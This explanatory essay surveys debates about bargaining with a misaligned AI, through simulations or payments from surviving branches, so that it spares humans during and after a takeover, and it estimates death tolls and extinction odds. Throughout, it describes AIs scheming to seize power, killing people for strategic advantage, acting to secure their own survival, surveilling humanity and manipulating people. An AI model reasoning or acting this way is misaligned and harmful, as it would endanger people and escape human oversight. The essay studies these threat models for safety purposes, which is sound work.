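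Deducting the payment in proportion to deaths means deterrence requires an even larger payment. An AI that kills half of humanity keeps half of its reward, so only the other half gives it a reason to hold back. To make that half worth 10% of what they own, the survivors have to offer 20% in total. If the same one-point advantage required killing an eighth of humanity, or about a billion people, they would have to offer 80%. If it required killing one person in a hundred, they would have to offer ten times what they own. For a given advantage, a proportional deduction is therefore least effective against smaller massacres.

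Matolcsi would still give the AI two of the ten planets for leaving any human population permanently alive and free. An AI that killed nearly everyone would therefore lose at most 80% of its reward, and the survivors would have to offer 12.5% of their resources to deter it.

They could avoid the extra expense by refusing to reward any AI that had killed people to gain power. But an AI that had already killed someone would gain nothing from the bargain by sparing everyone else. A reward proportional to the number of people spared at least gives it a reason to stop killing once more deaths would no longer help it.

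### An AI that mainly wants to survive

These amounts apply to an AI that wants the whole universe. Matolcsi also considers one that cares only about its own survival and its reward signal, or about finishing a difficult but limited task. The survivors could satisfy such an AI by letting it run on a server.

He proposes rewarding this kind of AI with a chance of survival. A simulated AI that builds a successor aligned with humanity and hands over power is guaranteed to survive, or to be able to finish its task. The successor may include a safeguard that protects the old AI. If the AI keeps power but permanently guarantees people's safety and freedom, the simulators give it a 50% chance of survival. If it refuses to cooperate and tries to harm people unnecessarily, its chance is at most 25%. He keeps this above zero to avoid making a threat.

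Suppose the AI is choosing between sparing people and a lethal strategy that would raise its chance of success in base reality by one percentage point. Let *p* be its probability that it is in one of these simulations. If it is, the lethal strategy lowers its chance of survival from 50% to 25%. Mercy is the better choice when

0.25*p* > 0.01(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be greater than 0.01/0.26, or about 4%. If killing would raise the AI's chance of success by ten points, *p* would have to be about 29%. Survivors could probably make an AI assign such probabilities fairly cheaply, because they could run a large number of simulations and would owe each AI only a small reward.

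But the 25-point penalty applies only to unnecessary harm. An AI that kills people because their deaths help it win could reasonably consider the harm necessary and expect no penalty. Since Matolcsi says elsewhere that he would approve less of an AI the more people it killed, the simulators might instead reduce its odds of survival in proportion to the deaths. An AI that killed an eighth of humanity would then lose only about three points, so a one-point advantage from the killings would be worth it unless the AI put its chance of being in a simulation above 24%.

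An AI that wants to survive could also make the offer less attractive by conquering the universe, simulating its own early life many times and letting every copy survive. Matolcsi argued earlier that a rival would struggle to outbid humans in planets, but this AI doesn't want planets and could keep its copies running with few resources. He admits he doesn't know how to reason about this strategy. He still expects the AI to spare the people on Earth because it would lose little by doing so, but that reason applies only after the AI has won.

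### Persuading an AI not to try

If no AI tried to take over, nobody would die in a takeover struggle. Matolcsi added a rule that rewards AIs for not trying, so that they would not seize power just to collect a reward for giving it back. If the simulators see a highly capable AI choose not to scheme and let its makers train it to share their aims, they save a copy of it from before the training changed its values. They then revive that copy outside the simulation and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and handed power to an aligned successor.

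An AI that only wants to survive could therefore get everything it wants without fighting. The survivors would find it much harder to persuade an AI that wants the universe not to fight. By the same rule as before, if *r* = 0.1, persuading it to give up an even chance of winning would take five times everything they own.

People in the AI's own world could also make it an offer, as *AI welfare as a demotivator for takeover* (2026) proposes. The post asks readers to choose for humanity between keeping the solar system and a dozen nearby stars for certain, and gambling between winning the whole universe and going extinct. Someone who valued every star equally would gamble even at tiny odds of winning. The writer might refuse even at 50%, because extinction seems almost infinitely bad and billions of galaxies seem only slightly better than a few stars. An AI with a similar attitude to risk might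 not attempt a takeover if it expected a good enough life without one.

The post suggests offering such an AI a reward for confessing that it planned a takeover and chose not to carry it out. It also recommends treating present-day models well, since later AIs may judge from this how humans would treat them. Doubt about whether the world is real also helps, because an AI that suspects it is still in a test or a simulation will be less sure that it can escape punishment. Nobody knows whether future AIs will be this cautious, and the post acknowledges that it offers no way yet to estimate their appetite for risk.

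*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* explains why this kind of offer might work before an AI is overwhelmingly strong. An AI that can take over easily and by many routes has little reason to worry about failure, and it can find a way around almost any specific rule against lying or killing. An AI with a substantial chance of failing must weigh how bad failure would be against how much better a successful takeover would be than the best peaceful alternative. If an AI has only a few routes to takeover, even a rough aversion to harming people might rule them all out.

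An AI of moderate strength may thus be the easiest to dissuade from a takeover, but it would also gain the most from killing people if it went ahead. Fear of defeat gives an AI a strong reason not to start a fight, but it could make things worse once the fight has begun, because the AI would then have a reason to do whatever makes defeat less likely.

### What would raise or lower the toll

If an AI does try to take over, the number of deaths depends largely on how far ahead of humanity it is. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt thinks the struggle could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most people, with an average of about a quarter across that range. He expects more deaths if the AI is weaker, because a weaker AI would find it harder to make victory nearly certain while leaving people alive. A much stronger AI could protect itself by watching people closely, using only a tiny part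 of its resources.

Killing could also continue after the AI had gained the upper hand. The AI might hold most of the power but not all of it, in which case people would remain at least a slight threat. Greenblatt thinks that exterminating most of them could improve the AI's chances of staying in power, perhaps significantly. Even if leaving people alive gave the AI only a one-in-a-million chance of losing control, the survivors would have to give up one part in 100,000 of their resources to make up for it at *r* = 0.1, which is a hundred times what Matolcsi thought they could easily raise.

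Other AIs might try to take over first and fail, killing many people in the attempt. Greenblatt points out that if there are many rogue AIs in different situations, at least one of them is more likely to benefit from mass deaths. The bargain would have to restrain all of them, including those that had never thought about simulations or did not believe in them. Greenblatt adds that measures against such attempts could save lives even if another AI eventually took over.

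Competition could also make the successful AI more violent. In the comments on the Redwood Research notes, one reader argued that if a misaligned AI feared that a rival might strike first, it would want to take over as soon as possible and would accept a riskier plan. The reader thought AIs that faithfully obeyed different humans would face the same pressure.

On the other hand, an AI might need human allies for a while, and killing people on a large scale would make allies harder to keep. Many people might survive the struggle for that reason. Once the AI no longer needed help, it would have little to gain from killing the survivors, and the bargain would have a much better chance of protecting them.

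Greenblatt also drew some hope from human coups, which he considers surprisingly bloodless, often because avoiding bloodshed serves the plotters best. One commenter thought the comparison weak because coup leaders usually need people to rule over and an AI would not. Another added that murderous regimes face sanctions, whereas an AI planning to take over the world would not need to trade with anyone. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off mineral wealth need very few citizens, yet indiscriminate killing doesn't particularly help them, though he conceded that it might help an AI.

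The commenter who doubted the comparison thought that human extinction or near-extinction would benefit almost any misaligned AI that still had to worry about humanity, because it would make the rest of the AI's plan simpler and less dependent on what people did. The commenter could imagine people surviving only if a single AI became so powerful so quickly that it could safely ignore them, and thought that Greenblatt considered this unlikely.

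Greenblatt answered that an AI could gain power gradually, and that killing large numbers of people early would provoke a stronger response and make the outcome less predictable. His example was *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast in which AIs gradually take control. He thought the killing at the end of that story barely affected whether the AIs would succeed, and that killing people any earlier would have reduced their chances. In a slow takeover like this, the deaths come after the AI has effectively won, when it gives up little by sparing people. Greenblatt also thought the AIs in the story could probably have made acausal trades some time before they killed anyone.

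He then asked whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's odds any more than killing 30%, because a payment that cannot prevent the first deaths might still prevent later ones. If killing 30% gave an AI nearly all the advantage it could get, it would lose only another 50% of its original reward by going on to 90%, since Matolcsi would still pay it two of the ten planets. If the survivors offered one part in 10 million of their resources at *r* = 0.1, this loss would deter the AI from killing more as long as the additional deaths improved its chances by less than five in a billion. That might be the case if the survivors posed no threat at all, but not if they could still fight back.

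### Why a billion?

People who expect a violent takeover but not extinction sometimes speak of about a billion deaths. In one forum discussion, a participant said there was a substantial chance of at least a billion people dying, and a commenter asked how that would happen. The commenter could imagine an AI killing everyone, killing almost 8 billion people while scanning the rest, or failing to take over and killing millions in something more like a major industrial accident. A toll near a billion seemed to the commenter a suspiciously narrow range between these outcomes.

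The other participant replied that several kinds of disaster could kill about that many people, including an enormous war, mass slaughter to make the AI's hold on power slightly more secure, and extreme environmental damage. The participant noted that a war that killed the same fraction of people as the Second World War would now kill about 300 million. The participant had little confidence in the estimate, which was a range of possible tolls, perhaps log-normal and centred on a billion. In such a distribution, a toll of ten billion is as likely as one of 100 million. Ten billion is more than the number of people alive, so anyone who gives a tenfold error much weight must also take extinction seriously.

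A commenter in a different discussion found a death rate of around 35% implausible even in a very violent takeover, and thought that both less than 5% and more than 95% were more likely. This would make sense if an AI either wins so easily that it hardly needs to kill anyone or faces enough resistance that it keeps killing until almost no one can oppose it. For the toll to fall in between, the AI would have to stop killing while billions of people are still alive. It might stop because it has destroyed the governments and armies that could threaten it, or because the survivors are still useful as allies. Otherwise, the bargain could give it a reason to stop, but only once the survivors were so weak that killing them would hardly improve its chances of winning.

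## How many people might die in all

An estimate of the total has to combine deaths during a takeover with deaths after it. Greenblatt attempted this in the Redwood Research notes in September 2025. He guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of the people now alive would die in expectation, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. The 50% figure is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In his estimates, everyone dies in a quarter of takeovers, and an average of about 35% of people die in the rest. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he gave nearly all his inputs, so readers can change one and recalculate the total.

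### What Greenblatt counts as a death

Greenblatt does not call it a takeover if AIs gain their power by trading with humans and mostly keep their side of the deals. He also excludes futures in which digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold a significant share of the power.

Greenblatt counts some people as dead even though their bodies or minds continue. If an AI rewired someone's brain to make that person approve of it, he would count that as a death. The same goes for any other change made without informed consent that the person would consider as bad as dying, or that produced a very different person. Uploading people against their will also counts, unless they would accept it after reflection. So does storing an upload and never running it, though he thinks running uploads takes so few resources that an AI with any reason to run them would.

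Extinction means that every human in this universe is dead, in the same sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Greenblatt does not count people who knowingly choose to die out or to turn themselves into something inhuman. An extinction still counts even if an AI later simulates new humans who have no real connection to anyone alive today. Greenblatt has said he imagined most deaths happening within a few years, although full extinction might take considerably longer. If our world is a simulation, his estimate assumes that it keeps running faithfully, so it excludes deaths caused by a simulator switching the world off after testing the AI.

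The rule about uploads could matter for a bargain that only secures scans. A commenter on the notes thought that most people would, on reflection, choose a far richer life as an upload over a bare shelter, but doubted that this amounted to proper consent if the AI had manoeuvred them into the choice. Greenblatt thought that the question made little difference to his numbers, because an AI has to gather people up before they die to scan them, and he expected this to delay the AI about as much as moving them into shelters.

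### Deaths from industrial expansion

Greenblatt starts with the chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from its own values or from trade, and puts this at 85%. He gives about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient or was racing its rivals. The chance that a motive exists and is sufficient is then

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

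which he rounds to 70%.

Some AIs might care much more. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that an AI would care enough about human survival to give up more than a thousandth of its resources, and he thinks this would probably overcome the impatience or the racing. He therefore lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%, which raises the chance that people survive the expansion to about 72%. He raises it slightly further to account for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, which leaves about a 25% chance that the expansion kills a large fraction of humanity.

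The 25% includes a 15% chance that the expansion kills everyone. Greenblatt doesn't derive the 15%, but it equals the probability he gives that an AI has no motive to spare people, and he thinks such an AI would kill everyone.

He puts expected deaths from the expansion at about 30% of people. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points. Another 7 come from the 10% of cases in which a large fraction of people die but some survive, which implies an average toll of about 70% in those cases. The remaining 75% of cases contribute about 7 more, which implies an average toll of roughly one person in eleven.

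### Adding the other causes

An AI might also want to kill people, or to change them in a way that amounts to killing them. Humans are prominent in AI training, so an AI could develop goals that specifically concern them. Greenblatt also considers an AI that harms people as part of a threat against someone else, though he finds it unclear why anyone would target this powerless group. He thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people now alive. He gives an 8% chance that such motives lead to many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.

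Greenblatt estimates that the takeover itself would kill 25% of people on average, which includes a 5% chance that everyone dies. Both figures are for cases where industrial expansion does not cause extinction.

He doesn't show how he combines the causes, but treating them as independent gives nearly the same totals. Humanity avoids extinction only if it survives all of them, so the chance of extinction is

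1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22.

For expected deaths, the shares of people who survive each cause multiply in the same way. About 70% survive the expansion and 75% survive the takeover. If an AI with a wish to kill also leaves about 30% alive when it doesn't kill everyone, about 93% survive that danger on average. Expected deaths are then

1 − (0.70 × 0.75 × 0.93) ≈ 0.51.

### What a perfect bargain would leave

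Suppose a bargain worked so well that industrial expansion killed nobody, and the rest of Greenblatt's inputs stayed the same. He has not published this calculation, but his inputs are enough to make it. The chance of extinction becomes

1 − (0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 0.09,

and expected deaths become

1 − (0.75 × 0.93) ≈ 0.30.

A perfect bargain would therefore cut the risk of extinction by more than half, but 30% of people would still be expected to die. That is about 2.5 billion of the 8.3 billion people alive.

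The true figure would probably be higher, because a bargain that offers an AI only a small motive cannot prevent every death from the expansion. Suppose it gave every AI such a motive, and the motive failed 15% of the time, as Greenblatt assumes. The failures would kill about 70% of people, and the expansion would still kill about 9% in the other cases. It would then kill about 18% on average, and expected deaths from all causes would be

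1 − (0.82 × 0.75 × 0.93) ≈ 0.43,

or about 3.6 billion people. The risk of extinction would still fall to about 9% if only AIs with no motive at all drive humanity extinct by expanding.

The death toll from the takeover might also rise. Greenblatt's 25% average applies to worlds in which the expansion leaves someone alive, and in most of those the AI already had some reason to spare people. A perfect bargain would add worlds in which the AI had no other reason to spare people, and such an AI might be more willing to kill while taking power.

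These calculations start from an estimate that already relies heavily on trade. In a later comment on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI cares enough by itself to spend more than one part in 10 billion of its resources on keeping humans alive at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give it enough reason at about 75%, provided that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody pays more for a different outcome. If these were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be

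1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 0.84,

almost exactly his original 85%. He accepts that they are correlated. If humans, on reflection, would not care about rescuing other humans, for example, he would become less hopeful about both trade and the AI's own kindness.

Without any trade, only the 35% remains, and the same arithmetic gives a 68% chance of extinction and expected deaths of about 80%. So by Greenblatt's numbers, trade of every kind, including trade with aliens the AI meets later, saves about 30% of humanity. Perfecting it would save at most another 20%.

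Greenblatt had by then become somewhat less optimistic. He now gave a 35% chance that rapid expansion would kill more than half of humanity or do something similarly bad to them, and a 25% chance of an outcome effectively like extinction. He didn't publish a new total. If both figures refer to the expansion alone, expected deaths from all causes rise to about 57% of people and the chance of extinction to about 32%. A perfect bargain would still leave expected deaths at 30%, all from other causes, because it would prevent every death from the expansion.

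### If AIs rarely have a reason to spare people

One reader of the Redwood Research notes shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but could not put the chance that an AI would have even a small motive to keep humans alive above 10–15%. The reader attributed about 1% to the AI's own values, 1% to trade with humans in surviving branches, and 5–10% to aliens, either through acausal trade or because the AI keeps humans to sell to aliens it later meets. These parts add up to 7–12%, slightly less than the reader's total.

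The reader gave the AI's own values only 1% because making an AI care about actual humans would require much of alignment to go right, and then it probably would not take over. The reader thought that any concern for humans that survived in an AI that took over would nearly always be distorted. Such an AI might be satisfied with crude simulated people who praise its work all day. The reader agreed with Soares that survivors in other branches would be too rare to have much to offer. The aliens would have to be kind in a very specific way, such that they would be sad about the loss of humanity even if a trillion happy beings existed elsewhere.

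If the chance of a small motive is 10–15% and Greenblatt's other inputs stay the same, the chance of extinction is 86–91% and expected deaths are 91–94%. The table compares this case with the earlier ones. Only the row for Greenblatt's estimate contains published totals, and the totals in the other rows come from changing one part of that estimate.

| Assumption | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
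|---|---|---|
| A small motive is only 10–15% likely | 86–91% | 91–94% |
| The AI's own values are the only motive, at 35% | 68% | 80% |
| Greenblatt's estimate | 25% | 50% |
| Every AI has a small motive | 9% | 43% |
| Industrial expansion kills nobody | 9% | 30% |

If the reader is right, the 1% assigned to trade with surviving branches lowers expected deaths by only about half a percentage point, or nearly 50 million people. But a bargain that worked perfectly would save more than 60% of humanity, three times as many as in Greenblatt's case, because so few people would survive without it.

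### The case for expecting everyone to die

Yudkowsky and Soares called their book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) explained why he expects an AI truly indifferent to humans to kill them all. He argued that it would take Earth's energy as well as the much larger supply elsewhere, though some people hope that supply would lead it to leave Earth alone. He expects it to burn the biosphere for fuel as long as doing so yields more energy than it uses. Even if the AI left the biosphere alone, he argued, Earth would freeze once the AI enclosed the Sun or took it apart.

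Soares also thought that an AI would have reason to kill people because they were potential competitors. A humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, and he expected killing people to be easier than watching them well enough to prevent this. One commenter disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent police per human would use little energy compared with what keeps the human alive, and far less than a trillionth of what the AI owned.

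Soares also does not expect people to survive by being useful. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and those that remain are mostly kept because some people like them. An AI that could rearrange matter freely could turn a human into a better trading partner, or into a machine that does the same work for nothing in return. People would be safe if the AI enjoyed having them around more than anything it could make from them. But Soares thinks making an AI care about them even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

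His expectation of death is slightly less absolute than the book's title. In the comments he called it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something similar to humans, but he didn't count it as survival if the AI replaced people with an optimized imitation. He compared such an AI to humans who want to preserve nature but would redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. Besides the sale of stored minds to aliens, he allowed that humanity might get a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. But he saw no plausible continuation of humanity that didn't involve something he would call death, and he thought it unlikely that people would simply live on, confined to the solar system.

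A commenter thought this mattered for how Soares and Yudkowsky presented the risk, because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Predicting near-certain death could therefore mislead people if the real danger was loss of control. Soares replied that people have always warned each other of lethal dangers without adding a caveat about the afterlife.

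Paul Christiano accepted that an indifferent AI might kill people for resources. He thought it more likely that they would die in a war between AIs, in a takeover by weak AIs, or because an AI had preferences about Earth itself, such as turning it into a giant data centre. If he is right, the bargain is best suited to preventing killing for resources, the least likely of these causes. Soares expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he did not particularly expect long fights over resources.

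Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticized the evidence for the whole case for AI doom. They considered Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the closest thing to a canonical argument for that case, and thought a book with that title should be full of evidence.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

A critic who replied to Greenblatt in 2026 thought the outcome would probably be either very few deaths or almost total loss. The critic gave a 29% chance that humans would go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant under total control in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that a superintelligence would kill more than 1% but less than 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it would kill fewer than 1%. From these figures, the critic estimated that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation.

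The critic did not show the last step, but a simple calculation reproduces it. Suppose that everyone dies in the worst 29% of outcomes, and that half of humanity dies on average in the middle 8%. Expected deaths over all outcomes are then

0.29 + (0.08 × 0.5) = 0.33.

These two groups make up 37% of outcomes. If they are the only takeovers, expected deaths given a takeover are

0.33/0.37 ≈ 0.89.

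On this reading, every takeover kills at least 1% of people, but Greenblatt's definition includes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If 29 of the critic's 63 points counted as takeovers of that kind, the same 33% would be spread over 66% of outcomes, and expected deaths given a takeover would be 50%, which is Greenblatt's figure. So the two may disagree less about how deadly AI will be than about which peaceful outcomes count as takeovers.

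The critic also groups the survival of a tiny remnant with extinction. A bargain that let a few thousand people survive wherever everyone would otherwise have died would therefore save the species but barely change the 89%.

One reason to expect so few intermediate outcomes is that people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, humans would resist desperately and either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. The critic thought that an AI would need an oddly precise level of concern to take power without violence and then let its factories kill billions. Societies also tend to limit damage until their defences fail, and then it grows quickly. Hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until they are full, and an army may protect civilians from genocide until it loses.

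The critic also drew a comparison with air accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few speeds and angles of impact would kill only half the passengers, and the critic thought that few combinations of abilities and intentions would lead an AI to kill only half of humanity.

The critic also doubted that a rogue AI would behave rationally. When present-day AIs defy people, it is usually because they have slipped into a hallucinatory or malicious persona, and the critic expected some future takeovers to look similar. An AI in that condition might kill everyone at great risk to itself, and would be a poor candidate for a bargain that requires it to weigh Earth against ten planets.

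### Where the numbers come from

Much of the gap between 50% and 90% depends on how likely an AI is to have a small motive, which no experiment has measured. People also disagree about what a small motive means. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes described a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. Unless the shopper wants variety, they will buy only peaches rather than spend 1% of their money on apples. An AI that cares slightly about Earth might likewise always choose an extra galaxy over Earth, even if that galaxy is only a billionth of what it can reach.

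Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI willing to give up a small share of its resources, however rich it turned out to be. He thinks people often care like this, since even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter agreed that this describes some human behaviour but thought it a bad fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The objection weakens the hope that an AI will care about people by itself more than it weakens the hope for trade, because a buyer who offers ten planets for one does not need the AI to care about Earth.

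Other commenters thought that trade could easily secure the wrong thing. One argued that some buyers might prefer humans frozen in their original state to humans who had changed over millions of years in poor conditions, and that uploads would let the AI sell to more buyers. This commenter saw no good case for putting the chance that trade would save people from something like death above 50%, and would have put it below 1% if not for the possibility of being wrong about the whole subject. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that was nearly as bad as killing them.

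Even with a perfect bargain, the number of deaths would depend mainly on how many people the takeover itself killed. If takeovers killed almost nobody, Greenblatt's estimate of total deaths would fall from 50% of people to about 35%, and a perfect bargain would reduce it to about 7%. If takeovers killed 60% of people on average, his estimate would rise to about 74%, and a perfect bargain would reduce it only to 63%.

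One commenter suggested a higher toll because an AI might start a nuclear war and rebuild afterwards with robots. Greenblatt thought that a large exchange would probably kill less than 25% of people, with fewer than a billion dying in the initial attacks, and he saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. The commenter conceded that their information was probably out of date. An article in Scientific American concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive. Nuclear war alone is therefore unlikely to cause extinction, but that conclusion may not hold if an AI also used engineered diseases or hunted down the survivors.

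Polls have not narrowed the range. *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025) found that 12 respondents gave a median chance of 15% that artificial general intelligence would cause mass loss of life. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%, based on answers from at most 12 people. The poll's author gave 15% to mass loss of life and 60% to disempowerment without it, which implies a 1 in 5 chance of mass death if humans lose control. The author agreed with Greenblatt that sparing Earth would delay an AI only briefly, and thought an AI would probably be kind enough to accept that delay.

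Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Greenblatt has revised his own estimate substantially without any new measurement. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He lowered this to one in three after thinking about it a little more, and later to about 20%.

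One reader of the 2025 notes said they never knew how seriously to take such percentages, and wondered whether people know too little to give a number. Another would ask only whether believing the numbers would change what anyone should do, and thought that here it would not, because even assumptions that looked very optimistic left an unacceptably high risk.

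## How survivors would live and what they could decide

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt counts people as survivors whether they stay in their own homes, move into shelters on a ruined planet or agree to live on as uploads. He adds that some outcomes for people who stay alive could be as bad as death or worse. Someone who expects people to survive a takeover could therefore have almost any kind of life in mind for them.

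### From a living Earth to stored minds

An AI would give up the most by leaving a living Earth to its people. Everyone who survived the takeover would still live there, with their towns, farms and families. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi hopes that the next generation could grow up, have children and keep improving the planet. People would choose their work, beliefs and local laws much as they do now, although the AI would limit what they could build.

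People in shelters would depend on the AI for air, food and warmth. It could save every living person if it built enough room, but people would need its permission for anything that took more room, including having children. One reader of the Redwood Research notes imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each living person it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives humans to use, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. Killing 8 billion people would lose this AI as much value as it could gain by using 8 million stars, so it would go to some trouble to keep them alive. But it would never give them a star, and the reader thought it would provide only what they needed to stay alive and plausibly happy.

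The reader's numbers don't imply that the AI values births, so it might prevent them to save space. Unless it also stopped people from ageing, the last survivor would die within about a century, and Greenblatt would count that as extinction.

The shelters might be temporary. A commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested that the AI could move everyone into a simulation or a space station weighing about a trillion tons, and make up for the inconvenience with happiness and immortality. The station would weigh about 120 tons per person, including the walls and machinery. After a few thousand years, the AI could turn another planet into a new Earth.

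An AI that only wanted to preserve the species could keep a few thousand people and let everyone else die. The population would need children to last, but the AI might decide who had them and how many. Their other choices would depend on why the AI kept them, since people in a zoo could not govern themselves the way a free community with its own land could.

Uploads would live in a world that the AI ran from moment to moment. The AI could give them far more comfort and variety than a shelter, but it could also pause, copy or alter them. They could have something like children only if the AI agreed to run more minds. They might not stay uploads forever. Another commenter thought an AI might quickly scan people's brains and revive humanity a few years later.

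If the AI only stored the records, nobody would be alive to experience or decide anything in the meantime, and whether a stored mind ever woke would depend on a buyer. In one possible sale Soares described, a civilization spreading through space meets the AI, asks whether the AI saved a copy of its makers, and offers a star for the copy. The buyers might then give these people a short further life, or restore them with extra resources and help them flourish. An AI would have a reason to keep such copies because some aliens would predictably pay for them.

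All of this assumes our world is real. If it is one of Matolcsi's test simulations, its people's future depends on the simulators. He would prefer to fill such worlds with humans with no inner life, or with actors from outside who had agreed to take part. If neither was possible without alerting the AI, he would owe the simulated people some kind of afterlife, good enough that even those who had suffered badly would end up grateful to have existed.

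### What Matolcsi would pay for

Matolcsi listed what he would reward so that an AI could take it into account. The table shows the rewards. The figures for killing half or 80% of humanity follow from his rule that the reward falls in proportion to deaths.

| What the AI does | Payment in planets |
|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alone and makes improvements that people accept | 20 |
| Leaves everyone alone | 10 |
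| Kills half of humanity in the takeover and leaves the rest alone | 5 |
| Kills 80% of humanity in the takeover and leaves the rest alone | 2 |
| Kills nearly everyone but leaves a small population permanently free | 2 |
| Kills everyone but runs them as conscious uploads | 2 |
| Kills everyone and only stores their records | No payment stated |

Because of the two-planet minimum, once an AI has killed 80% of humanity, further deaths don't reduce the number of planets it receives, as long as it leaves some people alive and free. It would receive two planets for a few thousand survivors, the same as for 1.7 billion.

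An AI that wanted the most it could get would compare each payment with what it gave up to earn it. Let *P* be what the AI expects to gain from the full ten-planet payment, allowing for the chance that it never receives it. Let *x* be what it loses by leaving people on a living Earth. Uploads earn a fifth of the payment and set the AI back so little that the loss can be ignored. The AI will leave people alone if

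*P* − *x* > *P*/5,

which means that *P* must be greater than 1.25*x*. An offer that only just made up for the loss of Earth would therefore buy uploads. Suppose that surviving branches have a tenth of the weight of takeover branches and that preserving Earth takes a billionth of the AI's resources. The survivors would then have to offer one part in 80 million of what they own, instead of one in 100 million.

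The AI would receive the same two planets for keeping a small free population as for keeping uploads, but the population would probably take more resources, so the AI would choose uploads. Matolcsi may not have intended this. He says he would reward the AI for keeping uploads if it found it necessary to kill everyone physically, and only if his superintelligent advisers assured him that the uploads had experiences like those of the originals. An AI that could easily have kept some people alive might not qualify for the reward.

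He doesn't say how much he would offer for shelters. If the AI guessed that comfortable shelters for everyone would earn it eight planets, it would gain only two more by preserving Earth's surface. If the shelters were almost no burden to the AI, *P* would have to be more than five times *x* before it preferred a living Earth. Offering a lot for second-best outcomes therefore makes the best one harder to secure. But if buyers offered nothing for them, an AI that turned down the full deal would have no reason to keep anyone alive.

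The extra ten planets are a reward for improvements that Matolcsi would approve of in the future and that people on Earth don't really object to. His examples are ending animal suffering in some way that doesn't bother humans much, and running a pleasant simulated afterlife for people who agree to have their brains uploaded. He would try to judge such changes conservatively and would largely defer to what people in 2024 would have accepted. An AI that wanted this reward would have a reason to win people over, possibly by manipulating them, and his approval is the only safeguard against that.

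None of these concessions would give people back control over the future. Matolcsi hopes to regain that control only from an AI with limited goals, such as its own survival. He would reward such an AI for handing power to a successor aligned with humanity. He has no clear definition of "aligned with humanity", but he expects the AI to work out what the simulators would mean by it.

### Who sets the terms

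The list reflects Matolcsi's own values, which he describes as a parliament of different factions. The utilitarian faction has no interest in the deal, so he drafted the terms to satisfy the conservative, common-sense factions, which want people to remain physically alive. He doesn't expect an AI to believe that he personally runs the simulations, but he thinks it could reasonably guess that whoever runs them has similar principles.

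That guess is most plausible if the buyers' history split from ours only a few decades ago, because they would know what people in 2024 cared about, and some would have lived in 2024 themselves. A civilization that split off centuries earlier might also want to save humans but have very different ideas about family, religion or what makes a life free. The AI would have no reason to follow our preferences where they differed from the buyer's.

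Soares thinks the buyers are more likely to be aliens. People who say they would rescue aliens killed by an AI rarely add that they would do so only for aliens who would have done the same for them. Soares takes this as a sign that the impulse comes from broad kindness rather than anything like a contract. If aliens also act mostly on their feelings, they might be kind to us, or they might want to reshape people into the sort of creature they prefer.

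Even a well-meaning buyer could do harm. Soares worried that aliens might give each person freedom and a budget of wishes, which many people would not survive. Greenblatt suggested that some aliens might give up a huge share of their resources to perform rituals on the original civilization, though he doubted it.

Matolcsi wanted humans to keep some influence over the terms. After Soares conceded part of their dispute, Matolcsi still thought that a successful humanity should run its own simulations as well as buying the freedom of doomed aliens. An AI might eventually notice that no friendly aliens were within its reach, and it would then need another reason to think a buyer existed. If it expected that buyer to be human, it would also have a reason to follow human terms.

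### Freedom under a guardian

Under Matolcsi's terms, people would have a great deal of daily freedom and little political autonomy. They could marry, worship, publish, vote and run their own towns and countries. But they could not remove the AI, which would own everything beyond Earth, stop them from building a rival AI, and intervene when a new technology threatened to wipe them out.

Matolcsi asks the AI to intervene only as much as necessary, but the AI would decide how much was necessary. To stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, it would have to know what people were doing with powerful computers. A cautious AI might watch all research closely, and might ban a field of biology that could either cure cancer or cause a pandemic. People could make their own laws and protest the AI's decisions, but the AI would control the only military force, and no court or election could overrule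 it.

Such a life could still be good. The guardian would protect people from the disasters that worry them most today, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and another hostile AI. A billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed, and many generations could live full lives in that time. Most people already have almost no influence over how humanity is governed, so many might notice little change.

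Survivors might also become rich, though the basic bargain only requires the AI not to harm them. An AI that wanted the extra ten planets might cure diseases or provide energy if people welcomed it. One commenter suggested asking for a millionth of everything the AI could reach, which for humans would be like living in a less dense universe. By Toby Ord's figures, that would be about 15,000 galaxies. If surviving branches had a tenth of the weight of takeover branches, people in the surviving branches would have to offer more than one part in 100,000 of their resources, a hundred times what Matolcsi thinks they could easily raise.

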